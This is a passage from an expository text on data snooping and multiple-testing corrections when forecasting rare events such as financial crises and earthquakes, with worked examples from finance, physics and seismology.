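With a thousand candidates and six events, an indicator that misses one event has a corrected p-value of 5.5%, just above the 5% threshold. More events are needed when indicators spend more time in alarm. If they are in alarm 30% of the time, even an indicator that misses nothing needs nine events to pass among a thousand candidates and fourteen among a million.

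A reader who does not know K can divide 0.05 by the p-value to find the largest number of candidates at which the result would still be significant after adjustment. The limit is 5,000 candidates for five hits in five and 108 for four in five. The search that began with only ten series covered more than nine times the limit for four hits in five.

### Four corrections on one set of p-values

The calculation so far controls the search-wide error rate, which is the probability that at least one worthless candidate passes the test, and it assesses only the best candidate. An analyst who wants a verdict on every candidate can choose among several procedures. In an invented example with ten candidates, the five smallest p-values are 0.0010, 0.0054, 0.0160, 0.0190 and 0.0400, and the other five are above 0.1. The table gives the cutoffs that four of the procedures set for the five smallest, at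 a level of 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Šidák | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0054 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.0160 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
| 5 | 0.0400 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| Number that pass | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

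The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of candidates. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the correction is valid however much the candidates overlap.

The Šidák correction sets the cutoff at 1 − 0.95^(1/K), which is Kolmogorov's formula solved for p. It is exact for independent candidates, but its cutoff is only slightly higher than Bonferroni's, and the difference doesn't matter here.

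*Holm's method* compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first failure. If the first candidate is real, at most nine worthless ones remain, so the analyst has to divide 0.05 by only nine. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never passes fewer candidates, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni instead.

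The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the K candidates from smallest p-value to largest and sets each one's cutoff at 0.05/K times its rank. The analyst finds the largest rank whose p-value is within its cutoff and accepts every candidate up to that rank. The third candidate misses its own cutoff but passes because the fourth meets its cutoff.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure accepts more candidates because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of worthless indicators among those declared real. A procedure that always declares 20 indicators real, exactly one of which is worthless, has a false discovery rate of 5% and a search-wide error rate of 100%.

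Which error rate to control depends on how the results will be used. Grosso and colleagues recommend the false discovery rate for screening, where later work will weed out the false leads, and the search-wide error rate for a final claim. For example, an institute deciding which twenty signals to monitor more closely can tolerate one or two false ones, but a government that will evacuate a city based on one indicator needs the search-wide error rate.

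In the running example, an indicator that scored four hits in five would pass Benjamini-Hochberg only if at least ten of the 1,000 candidates did that well. Chance would produce 0.46 such candidates on average, so about 5% of the ten would be worthless. But if no candidate works, every discovery is false, and the false discovery rate equals the chance of making at least one false discovery. Benjamini-Hochberg is therefore no more lenient than controlling that chance directly in a field where nobody has yet found a working indicator.

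Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee holds for independent candidates and for many kinds of positive dependence, in which candidates tend to do well together. A later version by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds under any dependence. It divides every cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which is about 7.5 for a thousand candidates. In the running example, this raises the required number of indicators with four hits from ten to 69.

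### Candidates that overlap

The effective number of tests is the number of independent candidates that would have the same chance of producing at least one that looks predictive by luck as the K overlapping candidates actually tried. It lies between 1 and K, and it is lower the more the overlap reduces that chance.

Overlap between candidates reduces their effective number less than one might expect. Suppose two versions of an indicator are each in alarm 10% of the time and share nine tenths of their alarm months, so that the correlation between their alarms is 0.89. The chance that at least one catches four or more of the five events is 0.00061, compared with 0.00046 for one version and 0.00092 for two independent ones. The pair therefore counts as 1.33 candidates. If the two versions share only half of their alarm months, the correlation is 0.44 and the pair counts as 1.92, almost two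 separate indicators. The reduction is small because, when one version has three hits in shared months, the other reaches four if just one of its unshared alarm months coincides with another event.

An analyst who sees high correlations among her thousand candidates and counts them as about fifty independent ones may be correcting far too little. The effective number also changes with the threshold a candidate must pass, so no single figure describes a set of candidates. Correcting for the full number of candidates, K, is always safe, and simulating the search on records without a signal can show how much stricter this correction is than necessary.

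### Scanning a lead time

Adjusting for the full K is far too strict when the analyst scans a continuous quantity. Trying every lead time from 0 to 24 months in one-day steps gives about 730 candidates. One-hour steps would give more than 17,000, even though lead times an hour apart produce practically the same alarms.

Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. A new particle appears as a bump in a histogram of masses, but physicists often can't predict its mass from theory. The local p-value is the probability, if there is no particle, of a bump at least as large as the one observed at a given mass. The global p-value is the probability of such a bump anywhere in the range searched. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) gives a quick way to calculate it, based on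 earlier work by the statistician Robert Davies.

Let q(θ) measure how much better the data fit with a bump at mass θ than without one. As θ moves through the range, q rises and falls. It can exceed a level c only if it starts above c or crosses c from below at least once. The probability that it does so is therefore at most the probability of starting above c plus the expected number of upward crossings. At high levels, crossings are so rare that counting them directly would take about ten million simulations for a 5σ result. But the theory shows how their number falls as the level rises, so physicists can count crossings at a low level c₀ and extrapolate. If the height of the bump is the only other unknown, the result is

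P(max q > c) ≤ P(χ² > c) + N(c₀) e^(−(c − c₀)/2),

where χ² is the square of a standard normal variable and N(c₀) is the average number of upward crossings of c₀.

In Gross and Vitells's test case, 100 simulated searches without a particle averaged 4.34 crossings of the level 0.5. For a 4σ bump, the level c is 16 and the local p-value is about 1 in 16,000. Their formula gives a global p-value of about 1 in 520, a trial factor of roughly 30. They checked the formula against about a million simulations and found excellent agreement at high levels.

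For large bumps, the trial factor is approximately 1 + 1.25 × 𝒩 × Z, where Z is the local significance in standard deviations and 𝒩 is the effective number of independent regions in the range, 5.58 in the test case. The formula does not include the step size. Grosso and colleagues explain that 𝒩 depends on the length of the range divided by the width of the bump being sought. In the discovery of the Higgs boson, the ATLAS experiment scanned masses from 110 to 600 GeV, and a trial factor of about 100 reduced a local significance of 5.9σ to a global one of 5.1σ.

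The formula assumes that q follows the chi-squared distribution at each mass, which requires far more than five observations. The argument about crossings still works for lead times. Suppose the indicator's 60 alarm months come as ten alarms of six months, and the analyst scans lead times from 0 to 24 months. As she increases the lead time, the alarms move along the record, and each event enters an alarm about once in 60 months of movement. The score rises from three hits to four when an event enters an alarm while exactly three of the other four are already inside one. The expected number of such moments per month of movement is

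5 × (1/60) × 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0003,

or 0.0072 over the 24 months. Adding the 0.00046 chance of four or more hits at the starting point gives a global p-value of at most 0.0077, so the trial factor is about 17, whether the steps are months, days or hours. With alarms of three months, it would be about 32. For a perfect score, the trial factor for six-month alarms is about 21 instead of 17, so here too the penalty grows with the strength of the result.

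This penalty also applies to an analyst who read a nine-month lead time off a chart and ran only one test. If she would have accepted any lead time up to two years, her p-value is about 0.8% rather than 0.05%. If she had scanned each of 20 series, the p-value for four hits out of five would be about 15%.

Experts can disagree about the trial factor even for a published result. One group of physicists claimed evidence for a new particle with a mass around 151 GeV and multiplied their p-value by 5 to allow for the scan. The reply, *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar with Mass around 151 GeV"* (2021), noted that a rule of thumb based on range and resolution would give about 14, and calculated a factor of about 12 by simulation and the method of Gross and Vitells. With that factor, the global significance was about 3.5σ. The critics said they could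 not correct for choices of data and tests that the first group might have made after seeing the results, because they did not know the group's plan of analysis.

Scanning lead time and window length together requires a more complicated version of the method, which Vitells and Gross later developed for searches in two or more dimensions. With machine learning, there may be no separate tests to count, because a flexible model adjusts to chance patterns anywhere in the data in a single fit. Grosso and colleagues warn that the model's effective number of tests depends on its design and training in ways the analyst may not know. Training only one model therefore does not remove the need to adjust for multiple tests.

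### The higher hurdle in finance and what it costs

Researchers in finance have argued longest about how strict such corrections should be. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, considered the hundreds of factors proposed to explain why some shares earn more than others. Researchers usually accepted a factor if its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, was above about 2, which corresponds to a p-value of 5%. Harvey and colleagues argued that after so much searching, a new factor should have a t-statistic above 3.0, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false.

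A t-statistic of 3.0 corresponds to a p-value of 0.27%, which is the Bonferroni cutoff for only about 19 tests. For 300 tests, the cutoff would be a t-statistic of about 3.8. The proposed hurdle of 3.0 is therefore mild for a field with hundreds of published factors and an unknown number of failures.

Critics think that adjusting for the number of candidates discards real signals. Chen calculates an upper bound on the false discovery rate. At most 5% of worthless predictors have a t-statistic above 2 or below -2. If a share s of all the predictors that researchers try pass this threshold, then at most 5%/s of those that pass are worthless. To estimate s without relying on published papers, he used 29,000 trading strategies that a computer had generated from accounting data without any theory, and 33% of them passed. Assuming that researchers guided by theory do at least as well, no more than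 15% of published predictors are false. He lowers this bound to 9% by using the number of strategies with t-statistics close to zero to limit the share that could be worthless.

He also found that the estimates of Harvey and colleagues agree with his own. One set of their estimates implies a false discovery rate of 9%, and their main figure implies at most 35%. In his view, they reached the opposite conclusion because they called a factor false if it missed the higher hurdle, when it might only have lacked enough evidence. This criticism seems right, because a correction limits how often worthless candidates pass but doesn't show what share of the candidates that fail are worthless.

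The best hurdle depends on how many predictors failed and were never published. The false discovery rate at a t-statistic of 1.96 is 5% of the number of worthless predictors that researchers tried, divided by the number of all predictors tried that reached 1.96. *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?* (2022) shows that limiting this rate to 5% therefore requires a higher hurdle only if worthless predictors outnumber significant ones, and that the missing results make the number of worthless ones hard to estimate. Under one set of estimates by Harvey and colleagues, the hurdle would rise only to 2.27. Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, put it at 1.8 for predictors good enough to survive journal review, and estimated that correcting for publication bias reduces the average return of 156 published strategies by only 12%.

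Later evidence mostly supports the critics. According to *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022), several large reviews found that almost all the published predictors can be replicated, continue to work outside the original sample and have t-statistics far above 2. But this does not make them useful to investors. Chen cites a study which found that published strategies have earned nothing in recent years after trading costs.

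Forecasters of rare events should be cautious about sharing this optimism. A share strategy produces a return every month, so fifty years contain 600 observations of its performance. The reviews also found that the published predictors are only weakly correlated with one another. A search for signs of only five crashes could imitate Chen's calculation by comparing the number of candidates that had four or more hits to the 0.46 expected by chance. If 20 of the 1,000 candidates did that well, the calculation would suggest that at most 2.3% of those 20 were worthless. But if the 20 were close variants of one series, a single coincidence could have produced all of their results.

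The objection about discarded signals is stronger when events are few. With five events, an indicator must catch all of them to survive a Bonferroni correction for a thousand candidates, and one whose true catch rate is 80% has only a 33% chance of doing so. With ten events, seven hits would be enough, and the same indicator would pass 88% of the time. An indicator that fails the correction with only five events may still be worth watching, but the analyst has no grounds yet for acting on it.

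## Repeating the whole search on records without a signal

Adjusting for the number of candidates requires counting them all, and the adjustment is too strict when the candidates overlap. An analyst can avoid both problems by running the same search on null records, which are simulated or reshuffled so that no indicator has any link to the events. If the search often finds an equally good indicator in these records, the best indicator from the real record is weak evidence of a real link.

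### The procedure

1. Write the search as a program that takes a record and returns the score of its best indicator. The program must include every choice that depended on the data, such as thresholds, averaging windows, lead times and the rule for dropping weak candidates.
2. Run the program on the real record and note the best score.
3. Build a null record, run the whole program on it and keep the best score, whichever candidate achieves it.
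4. Repeat step 3 until there are, say, 999 null records.
5. Count the null records whose best score is at least as high as the real one, add 1 for the real record, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value for the whole search.

In the running example, the analyst could keep her 1,000 alarm series as they are and draw five months at random to serve as events. If her real winner caught four events in five, about 370 of the 999 null records would contain a winner at least as good, which gives the same 37% as Kolmogorov's formula. (The figure is 34% if no two events may fall in the same month.)

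Unlike the formula, the simulation doesn't require knowing the number of candidates or assuming that they are independent. Every null record contains the same alarm series, so candidates that overlap in the real record overlap in the null records too. The procedure also works for a machine-learning model if the analyst trains and tunes the model from scratch on every null record.

The p-value is accurate only if the program repeats the analyst's whole search. If she screened 1,000 candidates on the real events and put only the 20 she kept into the program, the simulation would give a p-value of about 0.9% instead of the 37% it would give with all 1,000. Choices she made by eye are a harder problem because a program cannot repeat them. The best substitute is to have the program pick, on each null record, the best-performing of all the options she would have defended.

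The score also has to be comparable across indicators that spend different amounts of time in alarm. An indicator that is in alarm 40% of the time has an 8.7% probability of catching at least four of five events by chance. With thirty such independent indicators, the best score would be four or more in 93% of null records, and a good indicator with short alarms could not stand out. Ranking candidates by the p-value each would have had if chosen in advance removes this problem.

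### Four kinds of null record

| Null record | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random event dates | The indicators and their overlap | Scatters events that really come in clusters |
| Random dates for whole clusters | Also the spacing of events within a cluster | The analyst has to define a cluster |
| All indicators shifted in time together | The spacing of all events and the behaviour of each indicator over time | Few distinct shifts, and misleading if there are trends |
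| Simulation from a model | Whatever the model includes | The model may be wrong |

Random dates are the simplest choice, but they can badly understate how often worthless indicators succeed. Suppose that two of the five events came a month apart, and that alarms last so long that an indicator catches both or neither. A worthless indicator then has a 0.28% chance of catching at least four of the five, compared with 0.046% if the five dates were independent. Among a thousand independent candidates, the chance that at least one does this is 94%, but null records with five separate random dates would give an estimate of 37%.

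Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, describe how Wyss and Burford claimed in 1987 to have used an unusual lull in small earthquakes to predict a magnitude 4.6 earthquake near Stone Canyon, California, about a year ahead. Wyss and Burford put the probability of succeeding by chance at less than 5%, but their calculation assumed that earthquakes strike independently and uniformly over the area and the period.

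Moving whole clusters to random dates preserves the spacing within them. Seismologists often instead delete every smaller earthquake that follows soon after a larger one nearby, then treat the rest as random. Luen and Stark point out that these deletions leave a minimum distance between the remaining earthquakes, which makes them more evenly spread than random events would be.

A time shift leaves the events where they are and moves all the indicators later by the same number of months. Readings pushed past the end of the record wrap around to the beginning. A record of 600 months allows 599 shifts, which makes 600 arrangements including the real one, so the p-value cannot be below 1/600, or 0.17%. Shifts a month apart give nearly the same alarms, so there are far fewer than 600 independent comparisons.

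The lowest possible p-value is higher if the search scans lead times. Suppose the search tries every lead time from 0 to 24 months and the winner has a lead time of nine. If the analyst moves the indicators three months later, the same indicator gets the same score with a lead time of six. The search does at least as well as it did on the real record in 25 of the 600 arrangements, so the p-value cannot be below 4.2%, even if the indicator is perfect. Leaving out the nearby shifts would make the p-value too small, because a chance match would also appear in 25 neighbouring arrangements, and the real record has 25 chances in 600 of being one of them.

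Time shifts can also make a shared trend look like a warning. If household debt rose throughout the record and most crises came in the second half, nearly every shift will break the match between them, so the original alignment will look unusual even if debt gives no warning of crises. The analyst should first remove the trend from the indicator or compare it only with indicators that have a similar trend.

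An analyst can simulate any number of null records from a model, and the model can include trends, clusters and a changing base rate. But the analyst has to choose the model, and Luen and Stark argue that large earthquakes are too rare for researchers to tell which of several competing models is right. Researchers often make up for the shortage of data with rules that relate large earthquakes to small ones, generally fitted to data from other parts of the world. Economists who simulate financial crises face the same difficulty. If two reasonable models give p-values of 1% and 20%, the analyst should report both.

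### White's Reality Check and its successors

White designed his Reality Check for forecasts that produce a result in every period, such as a day's return. Let f_{k,t} be the advantage of rule k over a benchmark in period t, and let f̄_k be its average over n periods. The null hypothesis is that no rule has an expected advantage above zero. The test statistic is the best scaled average among all the rules,

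V = max over k of √n f̄_k.

To learn how large V could be by luck, White resamples the record, a technique called the bootstrap. He draws n periods from the real record with replacement, so that some periods appear several times and others not at all. He uses the same draw for every rule, which preserves the correlations between them, and he draws runs of consecutive periods to preserve dependence over time. For resample i, with new averages f̄*_{k,i}, he calculates

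V*_i = max over k of √n (f̄*_{k,i} − f̄_k).

The p-value is the share of the V*_i that exceed V. Subtracting f̄_k removes each rule's observed advantage, so that every rule is exactly as good as the benchmark on average across the resamples. Of the cases the null hypothesis allows, this is the one in which some rule is most likely to beat the benchmark by chance.

White tried the Reality Check on forecasts of the S&P 500 index over 758 days between 1991 and 1994. He took 29 indicators based on past prices and fitted a model to each of the 3,654 possible combinations of three. The best model predicted the market's direction correctly on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when tested alone and 0.204 under the Reality Check. A Bonferroni correction would have given no information, because 0.0036 multiplied by 3,654 is above 1. The 3,654 models were equivalent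 to only about 60 independent ones, though this estimate is rough because the p-value of 0.0036 rests on about two of White's 500 resamples.

Several researchers can share one Reality Check without revealing which models they tried. Each new researcher needs the data, the benchmark, the random draws, the best score so far and the largest value so far in each resample. They replace any score or value that their model exceeds and pass on the updated list. The p-value falls when someone finds a clearly better model and otherwise rises slowly. Forecasters of financial crises could track their combined search this way, although they would need to replace the bootstrap.

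A researcher could make a good rule look less significant in White's test by adding erratic, money-losing rules. The test treats even terrible rules as equal to the benchmark, so the added rules widen the distribution of V*. A 2005 test by the economist Peter Hansen divides each rule's average advantage by its standard error, so that erratic rules no longer dominate the maximum. It also leaves clearly inferior rules at their own poor level instead of raising them to the benchmark. A rule counts as clearly inferior if it is more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors below the benchmark, or about 1.9 when n is 600 periods.

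Song (2013) argues that one-sided tests of this kind can still have little power, so they often miss a rule that works, and he combines them with a complementary test. On White's 3,654 forecasting methods, with data from 2003 to 2008, the combination gave noticeably lower p-values than White's or Hansen's test. An analyst therefore has to choose the test before seeing the results, because picking the lowest of the three p-values would be data snooping again.

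White and Hansen test only whether the best candidate beats the benchmark. Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, extend the approach to the other candidates. Their procedure accepts every candidate whose score exceeds the critical value for the best score, then recalculates the critical value from the remaining candidates. The new value is usually lower, so more candidates may pass, and the procedure repeats until no more do. Holm's method works in the same way, but Romano and Wolf account for correlation between the candidates. Their guarantee on the search-wide error rate is for large samples, so it does not cover a record with only five events.

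### A century of trading rules

In 1992 Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron reported that 26 rules for trading shares based on past prices had each beaten holding cash when applied to the Dow Jones index between 1897 and 1986. They reported every rule they had tried. But traders had been experimenting with such rules for a century, and researchers are likely to test the ones that had done well.

Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, tried to reconstruct that wider search. They assembled 7,846 rules of five types that investors had used during a substantial part of the period, and applied the Reality Check to the best of them. To confirm that the longer list was more varied, they counted the distinct components in the rules' returns. The original 26 rules had 11 components above a small threshold, while those 26 plus a random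 sample of 474 others had 196.

The table shows the rule with the highest average return in each period. With 500 resamples, the smallest reportable p-value was "below 0.002".

| Index and period | Best yearly return | p-value for that rule alone | p-value allowing for all 7,846 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1897–1986 | 18.65% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | 14.41% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
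| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.43% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

The best rule for 1897–1986 bought when the index was above its five-day average and sold short when it was below. In the following decade, the same rule earned 2.8% a year, with a p-value of 0.322. A different rule did best in that decade, and it made only six trades. Sullivan and colleagues write in their introduction that the corrected p-value for 1987–1996 was nearly 12%, but their results give 15% for the original 26 rules and 34% for the full list.

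They also tested a strategy that an investor could actually have used, which was to follow, each day, whichever rule had earned the most so far. It made 14.9% a year on the Dow over the whole century but lost 5.5% a year on the futures.

The five-day rule passed the correction for snooping, so luck in the search probably doesn't explain its success over the first ninety years, unless traders had tried a far wider range of rules than the 7,846. But the rule then stopped working, and a low p-value does not guarantee that a pattern will last or that it was useful. Over the full century, the rule made 6,310 trades and would have broken even at a cost of 0.27% per trade. Sullivan and colleagues think trading probably cost more than that in the early years. When they delayed each signal by a day, in case some closing prices were out of date, the best rule's average return fell from 17.2% to 7.8%.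 That return was still significant, but on the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, the best rule's corrected p-value was 0.26.

Even a test that includes the full list of rules can give too many false discoveries. Anghel's *When Multiple Testing Procedures Fail Under Extreme Data Snooping Pressure?* applied such tests to simulated prices and to real prices of cryptocurrencies, shares and currencies. The tests failed in samples where prices fell, especially if volatility was low, and longer samples did not help. In falling samples, a rule needed a t-statistic of 3.85 on average to keep the error rate at 5%, about twice what it needed in rising samples.

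The cause is the benchmark, which in these tests was buying and holding the asset. Suppose a market falls by 10% in a year, and a rule holds the asset on a random half of the days. On average the rule loses about 5%, so it beats the benchmark by about 5 percentage points without any foresight. Anghel found that including the full set of rules removed the false discoveries due to chance correlation between signals and returns, but not those due to a tendency to stay out of the market.

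Similarly, if most of the crises fell in one decade, a warning indicator that was in alarm for most of that decade will score well, even if it cannot distinguish the crisis months from the months around them. Comparing it with null records whose dates are scattered over the whole fifty years would make it look skilful. The analyst can check for this by drawing random dates while keeping the number of events in each decade the same as in the real record.

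### When there are too few events to resample

The Reality Check could in principle also test warning indicators. The performance measure f could be 119 in an alarm month with an event, −1 in an alarm month without one, and 0 in every other month. Averaged over 600 months with five events, f equals the efficiency h − a, which is 0.7 for the lucky indicator. But that average depends almost entirely on the four months in which f is 119. White reports that in simulations the bootstrap was much more accurate when the performance measure had fewer extreme values.

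If the analyst resamples single months, about 0.7% of resamples of the example contain no event, which leaves the hit rate undefined. With three events instead of five, this happens 5% of the time. Only about 18% of resamples contain exactly five events. The one event that the lucky indicator missed is absent from 37% of resamples, and in those the indicator appears to have caught every event.

Resampling understates the uncertainty in the hit rate of an indicator that caught all five real events. The hit rate is 100% in every resample that contains an event, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 100%. Resampling only reuses the same five events, so it cannot show how the indicator would do on a sixth.

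The p-value is also wrong. For one indicator chosen in advance that caught four of the five events, the exact calculation gives 0.046%, but the Reality Check gives about 5%. After White's subtraction, a resample needs at least eight hits to match the observed efficiency. Because the resamples are drawn from a record with four hits, they average four, and about 5% of them reach eight. A worthless indicator would have averaged only half a hit. The bootstrap is far too strict here, but it can also be too lenient. An indicator with no hits in the real record has none in any resample, so it contributes almost nothing to the distribution of the best score, although it could easily have caught an event or two by luck.

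Sullivan and colleagues had the same problem with about 300 of their rules, which traded so rarely that a resample could leave out all of a rule's signals. Those rules' resampled returns almost never exceeded their actual returns, though about half should have. This did not affect the main results, because the winning rules traded more often.

Random dates, shuffled clusters or time shifts work better when there are few events, because they keep the number of events fixed. They give correct p-values if the null record is realistic, but they cannot compensate for having so few events. With three events and a thousand unrelated candidate indicators, 63% of null records contain at least one with a perfect score.

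### Accelerating earthquakes

Some seismologists believe that moderate earthquakes release energy at an accelerating rate in the years before a large one nearby. Many past earthquakes supported this idea, which is called accelerating moment release. To look for it, researchers typically drew a circle around a large earthquake, plotted the accumulated release inside it, and compared how well a steepening curve and a straight line fitted the plot. They often chose the size of the area, the starting date and sometimes the range of magnitudes separately for each large earthquake, to make the acceleration as strong as possible.

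Hardebeck, Felzer and Michael (2008), in *Improved tests reveal that the accelerating moment release hypothesis is statistically insignificant*, repeated that fitting on four kinds of simulated catalogue, none with built-in acceleration. When the simulated earthquakes clustered in space and time as real ones do, the search found acceleration similar to that in the real data from California, Nevada and Sumatra. Ordinary foreshocks and aftershocks, together with the freedom to choose the area and the period, were enough to produce the pattern. They could also find deceleration before the same real earthquakes when they fitted for that instead.

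Choosing the settings separately for each event weakens the evidence much more than choosing them once. If the chance of finding acceleration at a random place and date is 10% with fixed settings, the probability of finding it in all five of five cases is 1 in 100,000. If adjusting the settings each time raises that chance to 80%, the probability is 33%, and more events add very little evidence. The area and the period could instead be calculated from the size of the coming earthquake, using formulas that researchers had proposed. However, Hardebeck and colleagues found that these formulas were unstable and resulted from how researchers had set the minimum magnitude.

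Their result shows that this method would indicate acceleration whether or not it was there, so the method's past successes are not evidence that acceleration happens. The result does not rule out acceleration.

### Random earthquakes or random predictions

In the 1980s and 1990s, a Greek group claimed to predict earthquakes from electric signals in the ground, using a method called VAN after the physicists Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos. A 1996 volume of *Geophysical Research Letters* carried a long debate about whether the predictions had done better than chance. According to Luen and Stark, the participants disagreed about how many earthquakes the group had predicted and about which null hypothesis to use.

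In *Statistical Tests for Evaluating Earthquake Prediction Methods*, written for that debate, Riedel (1996) examines a test by Mulargia and Gasperini. They had compared the VAN group's predictions with earthquakes that struck independently and uniformly over time. Many of their p-values were 0.999, meaning that random earthquakes would almost always have matched the predictions better than the real ones did. The group might have been extremely unlucky, or its signals might have tended to come when earthquakes did not. Riedel thought it more likely that the test had counted many aftershocks as misses, although the group had not tried to predict them. He wanted Mulargia and Gasperini to repeat the test without the aftershocks, but noted that the VAN group had given no criterion for deciding which earthquakes to exclude.

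The selection of signals could also bias a test. Riedel proposed measuring the time from each electric signal to the next earthquake, to see whether signals tend to come first. He warned that if the group had discarded signals recorded just after an earthquake, the remaining ones would appear to precede earthquakes even if their timing was otherwise random.

In Riedel's example, ignoring clusters made predictions look worse than chance. Luen and Stark showed that ignoring them can also make a trivial rule look excellent. Their rule predicts that every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more worldwide will be followed by another at least as large within 21 days and 50 km. They applied it to 2,013 earthquakes from 2000 to 2004 and did not count an earthquake as a success if a larger one had struck within 50 km in the previous 21 days. The rule succeeded 85 times, so it missed about 96% of the earthquakes.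 They then kept its alarms fixed and shuffled the dates in the catalogue 1,000 times. The best result in any shuffle was 48 successes, which gives a p-value below 0.001.

The test correctly rejects pure chance, because this rule uses a real regularity, the clustering of earthquakes. But the test does not distinguish a new discovery from something seismologists already knew. Luen and Stark blame the practice of holding the predictions fixed while the earthquakes vary. The rule issues its alarms in response to earthquakes, so different earthquakes would have led to different alarms. Rerunning the rule on each shuffled catalogue would not be enough to fix the problem, because shuffling destroys the clusters that the rule exploits. The null records would also have to contain realistic clusters.

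Other researchers treat the earthquakes as fixed and the predictions as random. In 2001, Shi, Liu and Zhang compared official Chinese forecasts with random ones that favoured regions with more past earthquakes. Luen and Stark think random predictions that ignore recent earthquakes are too easy to beat. They would keep the real earthquakes and compare the predictions with a simple rule based on common knowledge. Similarly, a weather forecaster should do better than someone who predicts that tomorrow will be like today.

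Yan Kagan evaluated the VAN predictions against an automatic alarm that predicts another earthquake after each one above a certain size. Philip Stark used a version that tosses a biased coin after each earthquake to decide whether to raise an alarm. An analyst can repeat the coin tosses to see how widely the rule's score varies and to match its alarm fraction to that of the predictions being tested.

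For financial crises, the simple rule might be to raise an alarm for two years after any crisis in a neighbouring country. This rule is harder to beat than random dates, so comparing an indicator with it is a better test of whether the indicator adds anything. The comparison still depends on the same five events. If the simple rule catches three of them and the new indicator catches four, with equal alarm fractions, the evidence that the new indicator is better comes from a single crisis.

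## Holding back part of the record when events are few

With corrections and null records, an analyst tests an indicator on the same events that suggested it. The analyst can instead set aside part of the record, called a holdout, during the search and then test the best indicator on the events in it. By Kolmogorov's argument, a worthless indicator chosen this way has only its usual chance of matching those events. But the search cannot use the events in the holdout, and an analyst with only five events needs all of them for the search.

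### A holdout of two events

Suppose the analyst searches the first three of her five events and holds back the last two. With an alarm fraction of 0.1, a worthless candidate catches both held-out events with probability 0.1², or 1%. If she tests only a single winner from the search on the held-out events and it catches both, that is fairly good evidence for it. Catching just one is weak evidence, because a worthless candidate catches at least one 19% of the time.

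If an analyst tests 100 worthless candidates on the holdout, each with a 1% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The holdout tests therefore need their own correction for multiple testing. Without it, testing more than five candidates could push the search-wide error rate above 5%.

Real indicators often fail this test too. A real indicator with a long-run hit rate of 0.7 catches both events only 49% of the time. If it is among the 100 candidates and the other 99 are worthless, a candidate that passes is about twice as likely to be worthless as real.

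The real indicator may never be tested on the holdout, since it catches all three of the earlier events only 34% of the time. Among 1,000 worthless candidates, an average of one also catches all three. Requiring a perfect score in both parts is the same as requiring five hits in five, so the chance that any of the 1,000 worthless candidates passes is 1% with or without the split.

The next table shows results for larger holdouts, still with an alarm fraction of 0.1. The last column gives the largest number of candidates the analyst can test while keeping the search-wide error rate at or below 5%.

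| Held-out events | Hits needed | A worthless candidate passes | An indicator with h = 0.7 passes | Candidates she can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0% | 49% | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 78% | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.4% | 65% | 13 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 84% | 5 |

A holdout of one event is too small at this alarm fraction, because a worthless candidate would catch the event 10% of the time. For a single candidate, a holdout of three events is better than one of four. Two hits are enough to pass with three events, but with four, a worthless candidate would get at least two hits slightly more than 5% of the time, so the pass mark has to rise to three.

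### Ways of dividing the record

The simplest way to divide the record is at a single date. The analyst searches the record before that date and tests on what came after, as a forecaster living then would have had to do. This can show that a sign from an earlier period has stopped working. But the search can't use any event after the date, and the result depends heavily on which crises happened to come late. An analyst who knows when the crises happened can also choose a date that suits her indicator.

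Alternatively, a researcher can search all the data before a certain month, use the best indicator to forecast the next period, then add that period to the data and search again. Each later event is used first to test a forecast and then in the next search, so fewer events are reserved only for testing. But this procedure tests her search method rather than any single indicator, because the best indicator may change at every step.

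The early searches also draw on very few events. Suppose she starts after the second event, and one of her 1,000 candidates is real, with a hit rate of 0.7. About ten worthless candidates will have caught both of the first two events. If she breaks ties at random, she picks the real indicator 5% of the time after two events, 22% after three and 33% after four. Failure on the last three events would therefore be only weak evidence that her list contained no working indicator.

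She must also decide how much of the past each search uses. Trying several lengths and reporting the best is also data snooping, as Inoue and Rossi point out in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*. They propose tests that cover a wide range of lengths.

To test on all five events, she can leave out one at a time. She removes an event and the months around it, searches the rest of the record, and checks whether the best indicator she finds would have warned of the missing event. The removed stretch needs a gap on either side. If her indicators average the past year, readings from just after the stretch still include months inside it. If a signal counts as a warning when an event follows within a year, the missing event affects whether months just before the stretch count as ordinary. She can solve both problems by dropping an extra year on each side, which loses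 only ordinary months unless another event falls inside the gap.

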